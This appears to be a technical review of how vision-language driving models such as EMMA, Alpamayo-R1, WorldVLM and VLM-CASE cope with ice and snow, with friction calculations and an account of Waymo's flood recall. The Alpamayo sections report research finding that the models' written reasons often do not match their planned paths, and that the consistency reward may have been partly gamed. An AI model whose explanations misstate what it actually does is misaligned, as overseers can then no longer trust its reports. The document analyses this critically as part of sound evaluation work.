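Waymo, the robotaxi company, built an early model of this kind from Google's Gemini. Its inputs are video from cameras around the car, an instruction such as "go straight", and the car's recent positions, sometimes with its speeds and accelerations (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, *EMMA*, 2024). Everything except the video is plain text, including the output, which is a list of points that the car should pass at fixed intervals.

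In one example, the car is moving at about 4 m/s and EMMA outputs 25 points for the next five seconds, one every 0.2 s, so the spacing of the points sets the speed. The first point is 0.83 m ahead and the last two are 1.69 m apart, which means the car would speed up to about 8.5 m/s. If a stopped car were ahead, a sound plan would bring the points closer together much sooner on an icy road than on a dry one.

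EMMA can be trained on recorded drives alone, because the car's later positions serve as the correct answer. Waymo's internal dataset has more than 24 million driving scenarios, or about 203,000 hours. Friction is neither an input nor an output, and EMMA doesn't check its planned points against any formula for the car's motion. It can therefore allow for grip only by imitating what drivers did in scenes that looked similar.

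EMMA can also write its reasons before the path. It describes the scene, including weather and road conditions, then lists important objects and what they are doing, and picks one of 12 broad decisions, such as "Brake, then keep low speed." Writing out the objects, their behaviour and the decision improved planning by 6.7%. The scene description, which is where EMMA would mention ice, made no difference (0.0%). That figure is an average over all kinds of driving, so the description could still help on the few winter roads.

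Writing the path first and the reasons afterwards worked about as well as the reverse order. Hwang and colleagues suggest putting the path first when time is short and stopping the model once the path is complete. An explanation written after the path cannot have influenced the path, even if the explanation sounds sensible.

These results come from open-loop tests, which compare the planned path with the one a human driver took. On nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, EMMA's average error was 0.32 m over horizons of up to three seconds. But Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can solve many nuScenes scenes by simply extending the car's recent motion. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the model's path, and each move affects the situation the model must handle next. Testing EMMA this way would require simulated camera images, which take a lot of resources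 to produce.

### Alpamayo-R1: a motion model without friction

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) tries to connect a model's written reasons more closely to its driving. In the paper's experiments, the model receives images from two forward-facing cameras, the car's last two seconds of motion and sometimes a route. It writes a short reason, such as slowing for a stop sign. A second network then uses the model's internal state to plan the car's acceleration and how tightly its path bends for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.

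A simple motion model turns these numbers into a path:

**vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + aᵢΔt** and **θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + κᵢvᵢΔt + ½κᵢaᵢΔt²**

Here v is speed, a is acceleration, θ is the direction the car faces, κ is curvature and Δt is 0.1 s. The car's positions follow from its speed and direction. This is a unicycle model, which assumes that the car always moves the way it is facing. It prevents impossible sideways jumps, but it includes no mass, tyres or friction coefficient (μ). On a level road, a real car can follow the path only if:

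**a² + (κv²)² ≤ (μg)²**

κv² is the sideways acceleration in a bend, and μg is the most acceleration the tyres can provide in any direction. Suppose the model plans to brake at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s. According to the motion model, the car stops after 33 m. If μ is 0.3, the tyres can provide only 2.9 m/s², so when the car should have stopped, it has travelled 50 m and is still moving at about 10 m/s.

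The training doesn't explicitly account for friction either. NVIDIA's researchers calculate the target accelerations from recorded drives, and a later training stage penalizes paths that differ from the human driver's, lead to a collision or are jerky. Grip can therefore influence the model only through the caution of the drivers it imitates. The car's recent motion gives limited information about grip because it doesn't show how hard the brakes were working, so gentle braking on asphalt and hard braking on ice could look much the same.

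To teach the model to give reasons, NVIDIA prepared 700,000 video segments, each with a text linking a driving decision to its causes. Weather can be one of those causes, but the definition of adapting speed to the road lists curves, slopes, bumps, ramps, roundabouts and turns, but not slippery surfaces. Labellers must also prefer the immediate cause to background conditions. These rules keep out padding such as "sunny weather". One of NVIDIA's examples of flawed explanations from older datasets is a recommendation to keep a steady speed on a wet road to avoid slipping.

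A slippery surface is often a background condition, though. A driver stops for a red light on any road, and ice changes only how early the braking must start. An explanation that mentions only the red light leaves out the reason for braking early. In one of the paper's examples, an early version of the model wrote that the road was wet but missed some construction barriers. After further training, it described the barriers and steered around them, but no longer mentioned the wet road. The second answer was better for that scene, but it shows how easily an explanation can omit the surface.

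### Why "the road is icy" may not change the path

The network that produces Alpamayo's path uses the camera images and the car's motion as well as the written reason. The design doesn't fix how much weight the network gives the text. If the training data contained few icy roads, the network had few chances to learn to link the word "icy" with earlier braking.

NVIDIA measures consistency by converting the planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and comparing them with the written reason. During reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, the model earns a reward of 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. The table shows how a small version of the model performed as the researchers added rewards one at a time.

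| Training | Quality of reasons (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Consistency reward added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Safety reward added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding good reasons alone improved the reasons but made the path match them less often. The consistency reward reversed the drop in matching. However, the score seems to use much the same rule as the reward, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the rule. The rule also compares kinds of action, not distances, so a plan to start braking 60 m before an obstacle would match "slowing down for the icy road", even though a car at 72 km/h needs about 200 m to brake to a stop when μ is 0.1.

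*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from an independent test. The researchers kept the camera images fixed and replaced each model's reason with one that supported a different decision. They measured how far the path moved and subtracted the movement caused by harmless rewording. For scale, they compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras.

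In Alpamayo-1.5, a later version, changing the meaning of the reason moved the path by about 0.5 to 0.6 m on average, or 14% to 19% of the camera effect. In Alpamayo-R1, one kind of edit had an effect about 15% as large as the camera effect, and the other two had effects less than 4% as large. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, generally reacted more when the reason was missing or replaced with filler than when its meaning changed.

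A small effect can be safer when the altered reason contradicts the cameras, such as when they show a pedestrian but the reason given is that the way is clear. With black ice, the cameras may show nothing unusual. A written warning, perhaps based on a temperature reading, could then be the only sign of danger, and the car might barely react if text has little effect on its path. Manalu and colleagues changed driving decisions, not descriptions of the road surface. A more direct test would change "dry" to "icy" and measure how much earlier the car brakes.

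The researchers also checked whether each model's planned path matched the move described in its written output. For moves left or right, Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, so neither did better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset. This comparison may be unfair to the Alpamayo models because some of their stated moves are small nudges within a lane, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right. But the researchers also found clear contradictions when they inspected individual scenes.

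In another experiment, they erased from the images an object that the model had given as its reason for the planned path, such as a stopped truck. The model's new reasons no longer relied on the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the new path did not always follow the new reason.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that understand causes also plan better paths. It asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions barely correlated with path error (−0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model with the same language backbone, scored 70.6%. Replies that the scoring software could not read counted as wrong, so formatting may explain part of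 the gap.

Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in one scene, and its path did not change. Manalu and colleagues' finding of a modest effect is more reliable because they used 349 driving events and ran their tests three times.

### Alpamayo in simulation and on the road

NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in closed loop with AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions and can show the model what the cameras would see if the car left its recorded path. The test used 75 difficult 20-second scenes and compared the model with a version trained to produce paths without giving reasons.

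The full model left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for the other version, and had close encounters with other road users in 3% instead of 4%. The paper calls the drop in close encounters a 25% reduction, but one percentage point of 75 scenes is less than one scene, and the margins of error are two to three points. The off-road result is better evidence that training with reasons helped.

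Neither result reveals much about ice. Other road users in the simulator repeat their recorded movements, so they can't react to a sliding car. The researchers also excluded events in which the car was more than 4 m from its recorded path, to avoid errors caused by poor images, so a long skid might not count. *Alpamayo-R1* gives no friction coefficient for the simulated car and does not separate the scores by road surface.

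NVIDIA also put the model in a test vehicle, which drove through city streets without human intervention. The model took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan on the hardware NVIDIA used for timing, and a car at 72 km/h covers about 2 m in that time. The paper doesn't give the distance driven, the number of trips or the weather, so the test shows that the model can drive a real car but not how often it would fail.

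### WorldVLM: more collisions at three seconds

*WorldVLM* (Englmeier, Winter and Flohr, 2026) proposes dividing the work between a small VLM and a world model called LAW. The VLM takes one image from the front camera and writes what the car should do and why. An added network reduces this to a direction and a speed. These go to LAW, which predicts how the scene will develop and plans the path.

The table gives the main nuScenes results for three seconds ahead. A collision here means the planned path would hit something in the recorded scene.

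| Version | Position error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| LAW alone | 1.02 m | 0.44% |
| Modified LAW, no command | 1.01 m | 0.49% |
| Modified LAW, command from the VLM | 1.03 m | 0.48% |
| Modified LAW, true direction and speed | 0.27 m | 0.10% |

The version with the VLM had the same collision rates as LAW alone at one and two seconds, and a slightly higher rate at three seconds. The VLM's advice may not have caused the increase, because the modified version did just as badly with no command. The differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

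The last row uses the true direction and speed, which come from the path the model is supposed to predict, so it is not a realistic result. It does show that LAW can follow an accurate command. The VLM's commands were much less accurate. Even in the best variant, the average speed error corresponded to more than 5 m of travel over the three-second window. In a smaller test, giving LAW only the true speed reduced the position error to 0.49 m, while giving it only the true direction left the error at 1.18 m. Speed was therefore more useful than direction in this test, and it is also the part of the command that should change on ice.

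Englmeier and colleagues show examples in which their system leaves more room around pedestrians, but they have not yet tested it in closed loop. The VLM also takes about a second to respond.

### Can driving data teach caution?

People drive more slowly on snow, and recordings of their driving show this. A planner that imitates them could learn to brake early on visible snow, just as a warning system could learn to warn early. The datasets are also large and varied. NVIDIA's contains 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries in various weather conditions, and EMMA was still improving when it trained on all of Waymo's data.

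The training data may still include little driving on rare surfaces. Neither paper gives the number of hours on snow or ice. If one hour in a thousand were on ice, NVIDIA's data would contain 80 hours of driving on ice, and few of them would include an emergency stop. Collecting more of the same data may help only slowly. When a small Alpamayo model was trained on 2 million video segments instead of 500,000, with the amount of training held constant, its average error fell from 0.880 m to 0.874 m.

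Averages like these can also hide rare failures. If the path were 10 m off in one segment out of a thousand, the average error would rise by only about 1 cm. A developer would need separate results for icy roads to notice such a failure there.

Black ice is the hardest case for learning by imitation. Drivers often fail to see it, so recordings show them travelling at normal speed until the car slides, and a model that copies them learns not to slow down. The people who label NVIDIA's data discard clips of unsafe driving before writing reasons for the driving. This is sensible for a model that learns by imitation, but it probably removes some of the slides that could teach the model about grip.

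More hours of ordinary driving may therefore help on visible snow but would do little for black ice.

### Generated winter scenes

Developers can use generated video to add rare conditions to their training data. Englmeier and colleagues mention several models that produce synthetic driving footage for this purpose, including GAIA-2 and Vista. For braking, the path in the training data must also match the road surface. If a developer adds snow to a recording of a dry road but keeps the driver's original path as the correct answer, the model learns to drive on snow as if it were asphalt. The developer can get a suitable path from a simulator with the right friction or from a real winter drive.

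Generated video is not yet a reliable source for the car's path. In the VehDyn tests, cars in even the best generator's videos stayed within the friction limit less often than cars in the original simulator footage, and none of the test roads was icy.

Human ratings of realism don't solve this. Five people rated the object-erasing tool used by Manalu and colleagues 4.61 out of 5 on average. But although people can see whether a tool has erased a truck cleanly, they can't easily judge whether a car on ice slid 60 m when it should have slid 90 m.

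Testing in simulation raises the same difficulty, because a simulator such as AlpaSim calculates the car's movement separately from the images. A car on streets that look snowy would keep the same grip unless someone also changed the motion model. None of these papers tests whether training on generated winter scenes makes a car brake earlier on real ice.

### Research models and vehicles in service

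The evidence for these systems comes from very different stages of development.

| System | What its developer reports | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EMMA | Planned paths compared with recorded drives | Research |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Simulation and a test vehicle in city traffic | Research with a road test |
| WorldVLM | Planned paths compared with recorded drives | Research |
| Kodiak's VLM | Hazard recognition on board self-driving trucks | Company statement of use, without test results |

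The EMMA paper lists obstacles to using the model in Waymo's robotaxis, including the computing power it requires and its lack of lidar and radar input. A faster version that leaves out the written reasons produces three plans a second. The paper does not claim that the robotaxis use EMMA, so incidents in which they drove into floodwater are not evidence about the model, whether or not they use another VLM.

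NVIDIA has released versions of Alpamayo that developers can download, and Manalu and colleagues used them in their tests. But neither the release nor a drive in a test vehicle means that customers can buy a car that uses the model.

Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, makes the clearest claim of practical use. Its undated web page *LLMs Take the Wheel* describes a VLM that is part of the truck's perception system and does not plan its path. The VLM repeatedly compares camera images with phrases such as "emergency vehicles" or "person close to the camera", much as CLIP does. Kodiak claims that this can reveal roadside fires, smoke and blocked cameras without training examples of each.

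The page gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or warning times. According to the page, Kodiak was still working with the chip maker Ambarella to run such models in real time, so it is unclear how much the trucks relied on the VLM at that point. Kodiak could presumably add "icy road" to the list, but as with any CLIP score, a good match would not show how much the truck needs to slow down.

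## VLM-CASE: the model names the surface and a formula sets the limits

The planners in the previous section could describe a road as icy and still plan a path suited to dry asphalt. VLM-CASE, which Yang and colleagues presented in July 2026, makes that mismatch much harder. Its VLM labels the road surface with a word such as "snow", and ordinary software uses a formula to turn that label into limits on how hard the car may brake and turn. The VLM doesn't plan the path or predict collisions, so the system doesn't rely on it for physical prediction, which these models often get wrong.

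### From four labels to two numbers

Every 2 seconds, the VLM receives an image from the front camera and picks four labels: road surface (dry, wet or snow), weather (clear, heavy rain or dense fog), time of day (day or night) and artificial lighting (strong, partial or absent). Yang and colleagues ask for labels because they consider language models more reliable with categories than with precise numbers, which fits the *QuantiPhy* results. Software checks that every reply contains four allowed labels, but not that they match the image.

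A fixed table converts the surface label to a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow. The other labels each have a score, and the average of these scores is a visibility value between 0 and 1. Lighting counts only at night. A clear night with strong lighting has a visibility value of 0.83, and a rainy night with partial lighting has 0.5.

These two numbers set the safety envelope, the range of braking, accelerating and steering that the system allows at that moment. The system allows an action only if the tyres have enough grip for it, the gap to the car ahead is long enough, and the car can stop any sideways drift before it leaves its lane.

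A model predictive controller then chooses an action within the envelope 20 times a second. Each time, it works out the best series of actions for the next few moments but carries out only the first. It uses the latest labels until new ones arrive, so the slow VLM never delays the steering.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The rule for following distance comes from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes the model. They wanted a proof of safety because road testing would take too long. They estimated that a developer would need to drive about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours of driving, and would have to start again after every software change. RSS aims to ensure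 that a car never causes a crash, though another driver can still hit it.

For two cars in the same lane, RSS considers a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car keeps accelerating until its response time is over and then brakes less hard. The gap is safe if the cars still don't touch. The smallest safe gap is:

**d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f)**

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at bᵣ or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third term is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the smallest safe gap is zero.

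Whenever the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond in time and brake at bᵣ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof covers the whole journey because the car starts with a safe gap and each dangerous period ends without contact, so the next one also begins from a safe gap.

VLM-CASE sets bᵣ to μg or the brakes' limit, whichever is lower. The table shows the effect for two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with illustrative values of 0.5 s for the response time, 1.5 m/s² for the acceleration and 8 m/s² for the front car's braking.

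| Surface label | μ | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 13 m |
| Wet | 0.4 | 40 m |
| Snow | 0.2 | 95 m |

The system adds a margin when visibility is poor. Yang and colleagues write that a moderate loss of visibility adds only a little distance, but their formula raises the loss to a power no greater than 1, so even a small loss can add a lot. This makes the system more cautious than they describe. In their trials, the average gap grew from 24 m on a clear day to 39 m on a well-lit night and 48 m on an unlit one.

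### One budget for braking and steering

Braking and turning share one budget of grip, a limit that Alpamayo-R1's motion model leaves out. Yang and colleagues write it as:

**√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg**

Here aₓ is the acceleration or braking along the car's length, and a_y is the sideways acceleration. VLM-CASE calculates a_y from the speed v, the steering angle and the distance between the axles. In a steady bend of radius r, a_y equals v²/r.

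Suppose a car enters a bend with a radius of 200 m at 20 m/s. Turning requires an acceleration of 20²/200 = 2.0 m/s². On a wet road, the tyres can provide a total of 0.4 × 9.8 = 3.9 m/s², which leaves √(3.9² − 2.0²) = 3.4 m/s² for braking. On snow, they can provide 1.96 m/s², slightly less than the bend requires, so the car slides outwards even without braking. At 15 m/s on snow, the bend requires 1.1 m/s², which leaves 1.6 m/s² for braking.

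The car therefore has to slow down before it reaches the bend. The controller penalizes any plan that would use more than a set share of the grip for turning. When the label changes to "snow", the penalty begins at a lower speed.

The following-distance rule does not fully account for bends, because it sets bᵣ to the full μg, as if the road were straight. On snow, a car that enters this bend at 18 m/s needs about 97 m to stop while staying on its path, compared with 83 m on a straight road. The calculated gap could therefore be too short in a bend even when the label and the table are right. The penalty reduces this risk by slowing the car, but it is not a limit that the controller must obey.

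### The simulator trials

Yang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3-VL. Without fine-tuning, it identified the surface correctly in 84.5% of test images and got all four labels right in 42.5%. After training on 8,448 images, those figures rose to 99.4% and 98.3%. All the images came from CARLA, the driving simulator where they also tested the car. CARLA has no snow, so they laid a snow and slush texture over the road and lowered the friction by hand. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to three simulated surfaces, and real roads may be much harder to classify.

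The researchers created 66 scenarios and ran each three times, for a total of 198 runs. Speeds ranged from 40 to 60 km/h on a city map and from 70 to 90 km/h on a map with motorway sections. In the hardest scenarios, the car ahead braked hard to a stop. A run counted as a success if the test car stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance.

The table gives success rates for these emergency stops, with each rate calculated from 18 runs. The last two rows come from an ablation, in which the researchers switched off one part of the system at a time.

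| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controller, no envelope | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| VLM-MPC | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Envelope fixed for a dry, clear day | 100% | 94% | 50% |
| VLM-CASE | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VLM-CASE, adapting to friction only | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| VLM-CASE, adapting to visibility only | 100% | 100% | 50% |

VLM-MPC has no grip limit, and all nine of its failures on snow were lane departures. Yang and colleagues blame its speed in bends, but the steering may also have contributed. VLM-MPC controls only speed, so they added a basic steering controller.

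With no car ahead, every controller finished all its runs on dry and wet roads. On snow, the basic controller and the fixed envelope each finished only 6 of 18 runs, while VLM-CASE finished all 18 at an average of 44 km/h. Its closest distance to the lane edge in these runs averaged only 18 cm. When the car ahead kept a constant speed, all the controllers succeeded every time.

The ablation gives good evidence that adjusting to friction helps, since doing so raised the success rate on snow from 50% to 100%. The evidence for adjusting to visibility is much weaker. The friction-only version failed just once in 18 runs on the wet road, so the claim that the car needs both adjustments to complete every run depends on that one failure.

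VLM-CASE had no failures in 36 runs on snow. Even if those runs were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. They were not fully independent, because the researchers repeated each scenario three times.

### When the label or the table is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the road has at least as much grip as the table gives, the car ahead brakes no harder than assumed, and the car behind starts with a safe gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than the chosen limit. A later logical analysis, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), also restricts the scenario, including with a condition called "no comet". In VLM-CASE, the condition on grip is the most fragile, because the value of μ depends on one word from a neural network.

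The trials hardly tested that condition. Yang and colleagues set the table's values to match the friction in the simulator, and the VLM had trained on images from the same simulator. The closest test of a wrong label is the fixed envelope, which on snow acts as if the VLM had answered "dry". It used the same formulas as VLM-CASE but failed in half of the emergency stops and two-thirds of the runs with no car ahead.

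If the VLM labels snow as wet, the system expects a car at 20 m/s to brake to a stop in 51 m. The car actually needs 102 m, so the error adds 51 m. When the car reaches the point where it should have stopped, its speed is:

**v√(1 − μ_true/μ_label)**

This gives 20 × √(1 − 0.2/0.4) = 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. The next table adds some errors involving ice, using an illustrative μ of 0.1.

| Actual surface | Label | Expected braking distance | Actual braking distance | Speed where the car should have stopped |
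|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Wet | 51 m | 102 m | 14 m/s |
| Ice | Snow | 102 m | 204 m | 14 m/s |
| Ice | Wet | 51 m | 204 m | 17 m/s |
| Ice | Dry | 26 m | 204 m | 19 m/s |

VLM-CASE has no label for ice, so even a model that recognized ice would have to label it dry, wet or snow. The prompt reserves "snow" for visible snow or slush, so the VLM would probably label black ice as wet or dry. VLM-CASE also has no "unsure" option that could make the car slow down.

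A correct label can still give the wrong friction. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola photographed two roads in light snow. They looked alike but had very different grip. A friction value of 0.2 could make the car needlessly slow on the better-salted road, but it would be more than twice the real value on the most slippery surfaces the Finnish sensors can report.

Even a correct change of label can put the car outside the guarantee. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* assumes that some parameters stay the same throughout the scenario, but VLM-CASE changes a braking limit while the car is moving. With the illustrative values above, a car 20 m behind another has a safe gap on a dry road. When the label changes to "snow", the car needs 95 m. It cannot open that gap at once, so the proof does not cover it while it drops back.

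The label can also be out of date. At 20 m/s, the car covers 40 m in the 2 seconds between images and another 24 m in the 1.18 s the VLM takes to answer. If snow comes into view just after the camera takes an image, the new label may arrive 64 m later. Until then, the controller updates its action every metre using the old label. To leave the car room to slow down, the VLM therefore has to recognize the snow from more than 64 m away.

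### Fixed limits and worst-case defaults

Always assuming ice would avoid relying on labels but is impractical, as the earlier example of a 695 m following gap shows. Koopman and colleagues made this criticism of fixed RSS parameters in 2019. They also objected to choosing a "worst-case" value that the road will probably, but not certainly, stay within, because this hides the uncertainty without removing it.

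They proposed dividing the operational design domain into many smaller sets of conditions, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry roads and another icy hills. Engineers can prove a safe gap for each, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right one. VLM-CASE similarly uses a VLM to choose among three surfaces.

Koopman and colleagues also propose two protections that VLM-CASE lacks. The car should assume scattered ice in freezing weather, and it should drive defensively, usually by stopping, when it is outside all the conditions its designers planned for. They suggest that a new vehicle might stay below 20 km/h in many situations until engineers have shown that it can safely go faster. At 20 km/h, a car can brake to a stop in about 16 m even when μ is 0.1.

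Existing emergency braking systems do the opposite and assume dry-road friction to avoid false alarms, according to *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026). As a result, they may brake much too late on ice.

### Estimating grip from the wheels

When a car brakes or accelerates, its tyres turn slightly slower or faster than the road passes beneath them. This difference is called wheel slip, and it grows as the tyre nears the limit of its grip. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) explains that a car can generally observe the friction coefficient, μ, only near that limit. At lower slip, the relationship between force and slip offers some evidence, but measurements are noisy and do not always match the friction. Driving gently over ice may therefore reveal very little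 about how slippery it is.

Hariharan and colleagues tried to detect slippery roads during such gentle driving. They used signals such as wheel speed and torque from about 20 hours of driving on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice. Their better model correctly identified 98% of the samples with good grip and 92% of the slippery ones. The task was easier than real driving because it left out wet roads and slush. The test may also have been too easy because a new 4 s sample started every 0.1 s, so nearly identical samples could appear in both the training and test data.

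VLM-CASE also takes about 3 s to give a stable answer. A car at 20 m/s covers 60 m in that time, so it may already be well onto the ice when the answer arrives.

Other cars can use such measurements before they reach the same road. Ojala analyses a drive after it ends, picks out moments of high wheel slip and calculates μ by dividing the force on the tyre by its load. A statistical model fills in the stretches between those points and estimates how uncertain each value is. The method did better than common real-time estimators, but only in simulation. A map made this way could be wrong an hour later if the road freezes. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* estimates the lowest friction in each section of road, which is safer than an average when ice is patchy.

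### Estimating grip from the camera

The idea of setting a controller's limits from a camera image is older than VLM-CASE. In *Assessment of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Road Surface Classification*, Nolte, Kister and Maurer (2018) trained ordinary image networks to classify the surface ahead so that the car could adjust before reaching it. Yang and colleagues did not compare their VLM with such a network, so their trials do not show that the system needs a VLM. General knowledge might help a VLM recognize an unusual surface, but in this design it can report only dry, wet or snow.

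Some camera methods, such as the networks of Ojala and Alamikkotervo, estimate μ directly. Despite their errors, they could help distinguish a well-salted snowy road from a slippery one.

A camera method can also give an uncertainty range for each friction estimate. *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023) does this, although its researchers could compare the ranges only with those from a simple method. A cautious controller could use the bottom of the range. If the estimate were 0.4 and the range ran from 0.25 to 0.55, the controller would allow 82 m to brake from 20 m/s instead of 51 m.

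*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of uncertainty in the guarantee itself. The system assigns probabilities to different friction values and updates them during the drive. It allows only actions that keep the expected probability of staying safe above a chosen level. A language model, running more slowly in the background, turns a user's instructions into safety limits and initial estimates.

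This avoids treating one friction value as certain, but the system still calculates the probability of staying safe from its own estimates. If it assigned black ice a very high probability of being dry asphalt, it would wrongly calculate a high probability of safety. Wang and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping in simulation, not on real ice.

### Combining the sources

Each source of information about grip has a different weakness.

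| Source | Covers the road ahead? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| VLM label | Yes | Black ice, and differences within a label |
| Camera estimate of μ | Yes | Black ice |
| Wheel slip | No | Little information during gentle driving |
| Friction map from other cars | Yes | Recent changes and roads with little traffic |
| Temperature and weather | Yes | Cannot show exactly where the ice is |
| Worst-case default | Yes | Needlessly slow on most roads |

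Hariharan and colleagues recommend combining images, weather data and vehicle signals, and using how well they agree as a measure of confidence. VLM-CASE could apply this by using the lowest plausible value of μ. If the VLM answered "wet" but the road surface was at −2 °C, the controller could use 0.1 instead of 0.4. If the car then braked firmly and the tyres held, the controller could cautiously raise the value again.

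This would largely make up for the missing ice label on cold, damp roads. It would also reduce the harm when the VLM mistakes snow for a wet surface, since snowy roads are usually near or below freezing. But the vehicle would drive slowly on many roads that are cold but not icy.

If neither the weather data nor the camera revealed a patch of black ice, combining sources would not help the first car that drove onto it, because wheel slip would provide evidence only once the tyres were on the ice. Agreement between a VLM and another camera-based method would not add much confidence either, because both could miss the same transparent ice in the same image.

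## Waymo's flooded-road recall: water detected, car not stopped

A car can also detect a dangerous road surface and drive onto it anyway. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Its automated driving system detected water that might be impassable, but the car slowed and drove on. Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Manufacturers use Part 573 reports to notify NHTSA of safety defects.

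The recall report doesn't describe what happened in the water. Waymo told KSAT that the car entered the road during intense rain and that flowing water pulled it in (*Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road*, 2026). San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain that day. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

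### The recall and its interim remedy

Waymo recalled 3,791 driverless vehicles running its fifth- or sixth-generation system because, on higher-speed roads, they may slow down without stopping when they detect a possibly impassable flooded lane. The report describes only one incident, but Waymo treated the defect as common to every car with that software.

On the day of the incident, Waymo, which owns all the cars, tightened its weather rules and altered the cars' maps to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The new limits narrow the system's operational design domain and make a car less likely to meet a flooded road, but the report includes no claim that they change how a car responds to one.

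Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing that remedy. It is unclear whether Waymo had done so by late November 2026.

### Atlanta: a flood before the warning

On 20 May, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in Midtown Atlanta. Waymo attributed this to how quickly the storm developed, CBS News reported in *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. The car stopped in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory.

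Waymo's explanation does not cover some details in press reports. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a car in water almost up to its headlights. AccuWeather mentions a separate ride that day, in which a Waymo drove through flooded roads several times with a newspaper reporter inside and then left her stranded. If her account is right, sudden flooding is a less convincing excuse for that ride, because the car kept entering water after driving through some already.

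Waymo had applied its interim limits to the whole fleet a month earlier, but both cars still entered the water. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the earlier measure as a software update to address the problem, but the recall report mentions only weather limits and map changes. The Atlanta incidents are therefore evidence that the interim limits were not enough, but they can't be used to judge the final remedy.

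Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and then, citing forecasts of severe weather, in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Nashville was the sixth city where it suspended service. The company told AccuWeather that it was refining its operations in heavy rain and limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur.

### San Francisco: the car that stopped

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that water was spouting from manholes and had covered two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that a second car sat disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Engadget describes a video of another car that idled in the middle of a road and whose rider was told to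 stay inside.

These details come from local reports and videos. In its app, Waymo confirmed only that it had paused service because of the weather, at about 11 a.m. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in the online incident register The Machine Record, adds that Waymo claimed to have tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause. The entry is a second-hand summary, so it is weak evidence of what Waymo did.

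The car on Oak Street avoided the San Antonio mistake by stopping, but a good driver would have gone around the water, because other lanes were passable. The stop does not show that a new remedy worked, because the recall concerns higher-speed roads and Waymo's cars may always have been more likely to stop on city streets.

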